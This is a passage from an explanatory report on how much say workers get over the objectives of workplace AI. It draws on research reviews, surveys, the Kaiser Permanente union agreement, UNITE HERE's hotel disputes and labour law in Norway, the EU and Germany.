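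A European project called EnduRAI may produce firmer evidence. It is developing a wristband that senses muscle activity and warns factory workers about strain. EnduRAI's *Listening to Workers* (2026) describes plans to combine shop-floor observation with design workshops. The workshops start in December 2026, so there are no changed specifications to assess yet. The researchers intend to set the wristband's required thresholds in advance and to follow workers' wellbeing for twelve months. Workers would also be able to switch off individual sensing functions, and if many did, the designers would learn which measurements they had been wrong to include.

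## Reviews, surveys and labour agreements: how much say workers get

In the Aarhus case studies, researchers usually kept control over what to optimise. Reviews of many more projects found much the same. Outside research projects, workers' influence over a system depends mostly on whether they have a union, what it has negotiated, and what the law requires of their employer.

### Eighty papers on participatory AI

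In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 computing conference papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They also interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. The table shows how many projects gave participants each kind of influence.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
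| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The fourth row covers several technical choices besides the objective, so at most eight of the 80 projects asked participants what the model should optimise. Perhaps none let them decide, since participants can give input without sharing in the decision.

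The zero in the last row partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If a hospital dropped the idea of a scheduler after talking to its nurses, nobody would have written a paper about designing one. The sample also leaves out anything unions negotiate without a researcher present. On the other hand, researchers who publish on participation probably offer more of it than ordinary software vendors do.

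The interviews suggest that participants got so little influence because researchers had short deadlines, limited funding and managers with targets of their own. One researcher admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours." In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part, and some relied on stand-ins. Teachers stood in for children, actors played patients, and one technology company asked employees from a particular background to speak for everyone who shared it. The water utility that consulted only the person who prepares its rosters also relied on a stand-in.

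User research specialists also often acted as go-betweens. One interviewee who worked on the algorithm reported rarely getting to talk to participants, while these specialists did so often. That defeats much of the purpose of mutual learning, because the person choosing the features rarely hears a nurse explain what is missing.

Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, reached a similar conclusion using the ladder of citizen participation, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 to describe how much power people really get when officials invite them to take part. *The Right to AI* (2025) also applies the ladder to AI. It has eight rungs, which would look roughly like this on the imaginary ward:

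| Rung | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Invite nurses to a meeting so that it can announce their support |
| Therapy | Run a session to cure nurses of their resistance to change |
| Informing | Send everyone the new scheduling formula |
| Consultation | Survey nurses about weekends, then decide |
| Placation | Give one nurse a seat on a committee of ten managers |
| Partnership | Agree the weights with the nurses, so that neither side can change them alone |
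| Delegated power | Let nurses set the weights within a fixed budget |
| Citizen control | Let nurses run the scheduling |

Corbett and colleagues found that most of the recent work they examined informs or consults people, and little of it shares or hands over control. They also found that papers often make it hard to tell how much power participants had. This makes it harder to judge whether participation improves objectives, since researchers may describe an objective as made with workers when the workers only answered a questionnaire.

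The ladder measures how much power participants have, not the quality of what they produce. The encyclopedia's editors ranked fairly low on it but still produced detailed rules for their chatbot. These reviews therefore don't show that workers who are only consulted end up with bad objectives. They do help explain why there is so little evidence on jointly decided objectives, since they show that hardly anyone has set objectives this way.

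### Approval without power

Participation at the lower rungs can also do harm. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which involving people makes an organisation's project look democratic but gives them no power. They give the example of cities that require developers to hold public workshops before getting planning permission, after which the experts may ignore what people asked for.

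An employer has a practical reason to consult workers without changing the vendor's formula, since a few cheap meetings might be enough to make them accept the system. But collecting preferences achieved little on its own in the Danish eldercare trial, so this may not work for long.

Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. People participate through work when they label images or when their clicks train a model, often without knowing it or being paid. They participate through consultation when designers ask for their views during a short project. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues doubt is possible in most commercial machine learning. A nurse could easily participate through work alone if the scheduling software learns from every shift she swaps and nobody asks her what it should learn.

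They also point out that participation conflicts with the economics of software. A vendor can afford workshops with nurses while it builds a scheduler for its first hospital, but it then expects to sell the same product to a hundred more without paying for workshops at each. Nurses at those hospitals get an objective that other nurses helped specify, and the Florence project's experience suggests that it may not suit them.

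### A ceiling on influence over general models

The problem of scale is worse with foundation models. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that these models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far any affected community can shape a model intended for almost every use. A developer building a model for one hospital ward knows who it will affect. But nurses are a tiny fraction of the people affected by a general model, and when a developer trains one, nobody knows yet what it will do in a hospital.

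Suresh and colleagues looked at how developers of such models already gather people's views. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. That second model then serves as the reward. The raters are usually contractors or online workers, and the development team decides what counts as a better answer. These workers supply the content of the objective, since their judgements go directly into the reward function, but they have almost no authority over it.

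Written principles, like those in the public constitution that Anthropic tested, give people somewhat more influence. But Suresh and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee how a principle will affect the trained model, and that participants have little say in whether or where anyone uses it.

They propose moving participation closer to the work. They add a "subfloor" between the general "foundation" and the "surface", which is a particular application. In the subfloor, people in one field, such as clinical care, develop shared tools, standards and governance. For example, hospitals and nursing unions might agree on a common test for every system that drafts handover notes, so that each ward doesn't have to invent its own.

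Much of an objective can still be decided at these upper layers. The next table applies this to a hospital that buys products built on models trained elsewhere.

| What the hospital can still change | What nurses could contribute | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | What a good handover note has to include | The model may not follow them reliably |
| Examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of data | Notes they have corrected, or rotas they would accept | Faults the model brings from its earlier training |
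| Thresholds | How many false alarms are worth one early warning | A model that predicts the wrong thing |
| Constraints | Eleven hours between shifts | Anything the software doesn't record |
| Rules of use | Which tasks stay with people, and who can overrule the system | The pressure to agree with it on a busy night |

A threshold looks like a technical setting, but it contains a judgement about harm. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a patient is getting dangerously ill, and missing such a patient is *m* times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when

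$$p\,m > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{m+1}$$

If missing a patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at a predicted risk of 5%, and if it is nine times as bad, at 10%. Nurses who know that their colleagues have begun to ignore the alarms have good reason to argue for the higher threshold, and the hospital can adopt it without retraining the model. These thresholds are right only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Changing the threshold would not have fixed a sepsis model that had learned to predict when doctors would notice the illness themselves.

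Workers can therefore have a good deal of influence without changing the general model, if the vendor leaves these settings open and the employer lets workers take part. Suresh and colleagues would probably add that influence over a prompt is a poor substitute for a say in whether the hospital buys the product.

### What workers report

Surveys cover far more workplaces than research projects do. *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports OECD surveys of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, carried out in early 2022. Workers who used AI were more likely to say that it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted workers or their representatives about new technology.

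This finding offers some support for consultation, but it may arise because good employers both consult their staff and buy better tools. The surveys also came before ChatGPT, so most respondents were describing older kinds of AI.

More recent British figures come from *Governing the Innovation Ecosystem*, published in September 2026 by the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation that surveyed more than 5,000 working adults. Those who thought they had stronger rights at work were more likely to have technology that helped them while leaving them room for judgement, and less likely to face some forms of algorithmic monitoring and control. People with access to a union tended to report stronger rights. Other ways of giving workers a voice weren't reliably associated with protection from harmful forms of automation.

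The last finding fits what the unions of the 1970s believed about bargaining strength, but it is only a correlation. Senior employees tend to have both more freedom and a stronger sense of their rights, and a worker whose software interferes little with her work may conclude that her rights are strong. The survey also can't show whether unions got any system's objective changed or mostly limited how employers used the system.

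The Stanford study *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 American workers what they wanted from AI before it arrived. The workers rated tasks from their own occupations, 844 in all, by how much they wanted AI to do them, and AI experts separately judged how feasible this was. The workers favoured AI doing 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work.

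Comparing the two sets of ratings sorts the tasks into four groups:

| | Experts think AI can do it | Experts think AI can't yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | Build it | A good subject for research |
| Workers don't want it automated | Expect resistance | Leave it alone |

When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to these tasks, about 41% of the matches fell in the bottom row. Investors and workers evidently have different ideas about which problems AI should solve. The experts' judgements are already dated, because AI agents can now do much that they couldn't in early 2025. Many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left, though the workers' wishes may have changed less.

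The study covers which tasks to automate, the first choice in setting any objective, but not what a system should aim for once it is built. A nurse may be happy to let software draft the rota but object strongly to a formula that counts only cost. Some workers may also have opposed automating a task because their job depends on it.

Workers' survey answers are good evidence of whether anyone told them about a system or asked for their views, and of what they wanted. They are weaker evidence of how well the system works, for the same reasons as in the older statistics on user participation. It would help to ask both workers and their employer what changed after the consultation.

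### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

In 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer and hospital group with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated perhaps the most ambitious AI agreement with organised labour in the United States. The agreement is with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's nurses, technicians and other staff.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes talks in which 17 union representatives and 17 managers met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in total. The researchers observed the talks but not management's private discussions. They weren't complete outsiders, because Kochan had earlier presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in AI, and the parties could comment on the report before publication.

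Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) is the text they agreed. These are the parts that bear on which problems AI should solve and what it should aim for:

| Subject | What the parties agreed | How far it reaches the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Employee voice | Employees' input will enter the life cycle of AI, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions | Workers may help to set an aim, but have no guarantee of this for any particular system |
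| National task force | Five union and five management members discuss technology that affects two or more regions, and make recommendations | Advice, with no power to approve or reject |
| Unit-based teams | Front-line staff and managers in each department get training and a better database for proposing ideas | Workers can name problems, but others decide which to pursue |
| Relational care | AI must complement clinical judgement and professional practice, and people can intervene "as appropriate" | A general constraint on every system |
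| Ethical use | The parties commit to avoiding discrimination, bias and inequity | Another general constraint |
| Monitoring | Kaiser will tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance | Information only |

The unit-based teams may matter most. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of them, and they already meet regularly to discuss how to improve the work. A team could report that its nurses lose an hour a day looking for equipment, much as the repair workers at Örebro complained about missing tools, and somebody could then look for software that helps. Workers would then influence which problem to solve, a choice vendors and executives usually make before anyone else hears about it. But the parties did not specify which regional body would sort through the ideas or how the best ones would reach the task force.

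The longest argument was over the word "inception". The unions wanted workers involved from the moment anyone defined a problem for AI to solve. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some thought workers could not realistically be involved until implementation was being planned, when the aim and usually the product are already fixed. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, because no one could say when a project had begun. The phrase "may include" seems to be a compromise between these positions.

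The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, since different regions and departments buy their own technology. Another proposal was to put union members on the existing technology committees, but managers objected that these deal with confidential and specialised matters. Few of the managers at the table made technology decisions themselves, so it was difficult for them to share those decisions with the unions. Some union members wondered who did make them.

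Kochan and colleagues admire the agreement, but they acknowledge that its opening statement of values doesn't set clear, enforceable limits. They also think the agreement focuses less on protecting employees than some other unions' agreements do. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, a summary of their report, describes worker input into "every stage of decision-making", which is stronger than the signed text. Like the Norwegian data agreements of the 1970s, the agreement gives workers information and a chance to be heard but leaves the decision with management.

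Unlike most workers, Kaiser's employees already have an older contract that protects them against layoffs when technology changes. Kochan and colleagues think this is partly why job security came up only briefly in the talks. Kaiser would therefore be a good place to test whether job security improves what workers contribute to a specification.

The wider relationship has since deteriorated. Talks over pay led to two strikes, and Kaiser ended national bargaining early in 2026. Kaiser Permanente (2026) credits the move to local talks with breaking the deadlock. In March the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract, and the task force was due within 120 days of ratification. The task force is meant to assess how well the agreement works, but there are no results yet, so there is no evidence that the agreement has improved the objective of any system at Kaiser.

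### Housekeepers, room lists and a workshop in Wales

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and catering workers in North America, has bargained over specific systems for longer. Its interest grew partly out of a Marriott app that assigned housekeepers the next room to clean. Fortune reports that the app sent them back and forth between floors when rooms just down the hall still needed cleaning. After a 2018 strike, the workers won a contract that requires management to give them 165 days' notice of new technology.

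Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told a United States Senate committee that contracts covering more than two-thirds of UNITE HERE's members now require employers to negotiate over new technology and the changes it causes. The union can demand these negotiations before a contract expires. *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*, published by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute in September 2026, reports that the union has used this right more than a hundred times. Aramayo, who leads the union's branch in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, says winning the clause has in several cases taken a strike or the threat of one.

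The union also asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record their assignments, to collect evidence on what the algorithms did. One housekeeper had 11 rooms on two floors, and the software made her change floors four times and switch between wings three more times, pushing a heavy cart. In other cases the software gave housekeepers all the rooms of departing guests first. Those rooms need fresh linen and a deep clean, so housekeepers who can choose usually alternate them with lighter ones to rest their muscles.

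A system that rewards having rooms ready on time and ignores the physical strain on cleaners would produce lists like these. Aramayo doesn't say what the software optimised, and he blames the way managers set it up as well as its designers. But the housekeepers clearly identified burdens that the system was neglecting, using records of real shifts, which are more convincing than complaints. He doesn't say how common the worst lists were.

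In some agreements, the union got the software changed to recommend an order of rooms instead of dictating one. The software's objective stays the same, but the housekeeper can correct for what it omits. This is a sensible remedy when a third-party vendor controls the formula, and it lets her use information that no formula includes, such as how her back feels that day. However, she has to make the same correction every morning, and a manager may still ask why she ignored the list. Aramayo says only that the change will "hopefully" prevent injuries, and gives no figures.

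British unions are at an earlier stage. The Welsh branch of the Trades Union Congress published *Worker-centred technology* on November 18, 2026. For the report, Philippa Collins and Sandy Gould ran a one-day workshop with more than 20 union representatives and officials. Participants wanted systems that workers can trust, that maintain workers' skills, that remain under human oversight, and that workers and employers govern together.

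Like the demands from Örebro, most of these wishes limit what a system may do or who controls it. The wishes are too general to put into a reward function. The participants came through the union's own networks, so they may care more about shared governance than other workers do. Collins and Gould recommend pilots in a part of the Welsh economy open to the idea. A pilot that compared a jointly specified system with an ordinary one would provide evidence that is missing almost everywhere else.

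### Rights to know, to be heard and to decide

The law can give workers influence that doesn't depend on a strike, but how much they get varies with the kind of right. An employer that must inform its workers can choose any objective, as long as it tells them. If it must consult them, it has to listen before it chooses. Only a right to co-decide stops it from going ahead without their agreement.

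Norway has gone unusually far towards involving workers in design. Section 4-2 of its Working Environment Act covers the systems that employers use to plan and carry out work. Employers must keep employees and their elected representatives informed about these systems and train them to understand them, and employees "shall take part in designing them". A scheduler that learns from data is a system for planning work, so a Norwegian nurse has a good argument for being involved in its design. But the section doesn't specify how much influence employees should have, or what happens if the nurses and the hospital disagree about the weights.

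The European Union's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride services. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. In any country that missed the deadline, workers will mostly have to wait until the directive is in national law before they can use the rights it gives them against a private company.

Under the directive, platforms must tell workers the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the relative importance of each. For the imaginary ward's formula, that would mean revealing roughly what *a*, *b* and *c* are. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one, within reason. The Örebro workers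 similarly wanted the cost of the union's own investigation counted as part of the investment.

The directive also forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This limits the objective itself, whatever the company's aims, though courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. Most nurses and housekeepers get none of these rights because they don't work for platforms. Once the relevant part of the EU's AI Act applies, employers in general will have to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work.

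German law comes closest to a shared decision. Under the Works Constitution Act, an elected works council must agree to the start and end of daily working hours, and to technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

| Source of the right | Strongest right over the system | Who decides if they disagree |
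|---|---|---|
| Kaiser agreement | To make recommendations | Kaiser |
| UNITE HERE's contracts | To negotiate over new technology and its effects | Depends on the contract and on bargaining strength |
| Norway, section 4-2 | To take part in design | The section doesn't say |
| Platform Work Directive | To know the main parameters and be consulted | The platform, within the limits on pressure and health |
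| German Works Constitution Act | To agree on working hours and monitoring technology | A conciliation committee |

British proposals differ on how much say workers should have over AI. According to *Strike while the AI is hot* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a report by the think tank IPPR, the report calls for a legal duty to consult workers and unions about AI. IFOW wants a legal right to bargain collectively over its introduction and use. The difference would matter if a hospital heard nurses' case for more rest and rejected it as too expensive, because a right to bargain would let the nurses negotiate over that decision.

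Even in Germany, a works council's right covers working hours and monitoring but not the formula that sets the hours. A works council in a private hospital could refuse rotas with short rests between shifts until the hospital changed the software, which gives the hospital a strong reason to discuss the formula's weights in advance. But because patients don't elect the council, it could also agree to rotas that suit its members and leave the least experienced nurses on the ward at weekends.
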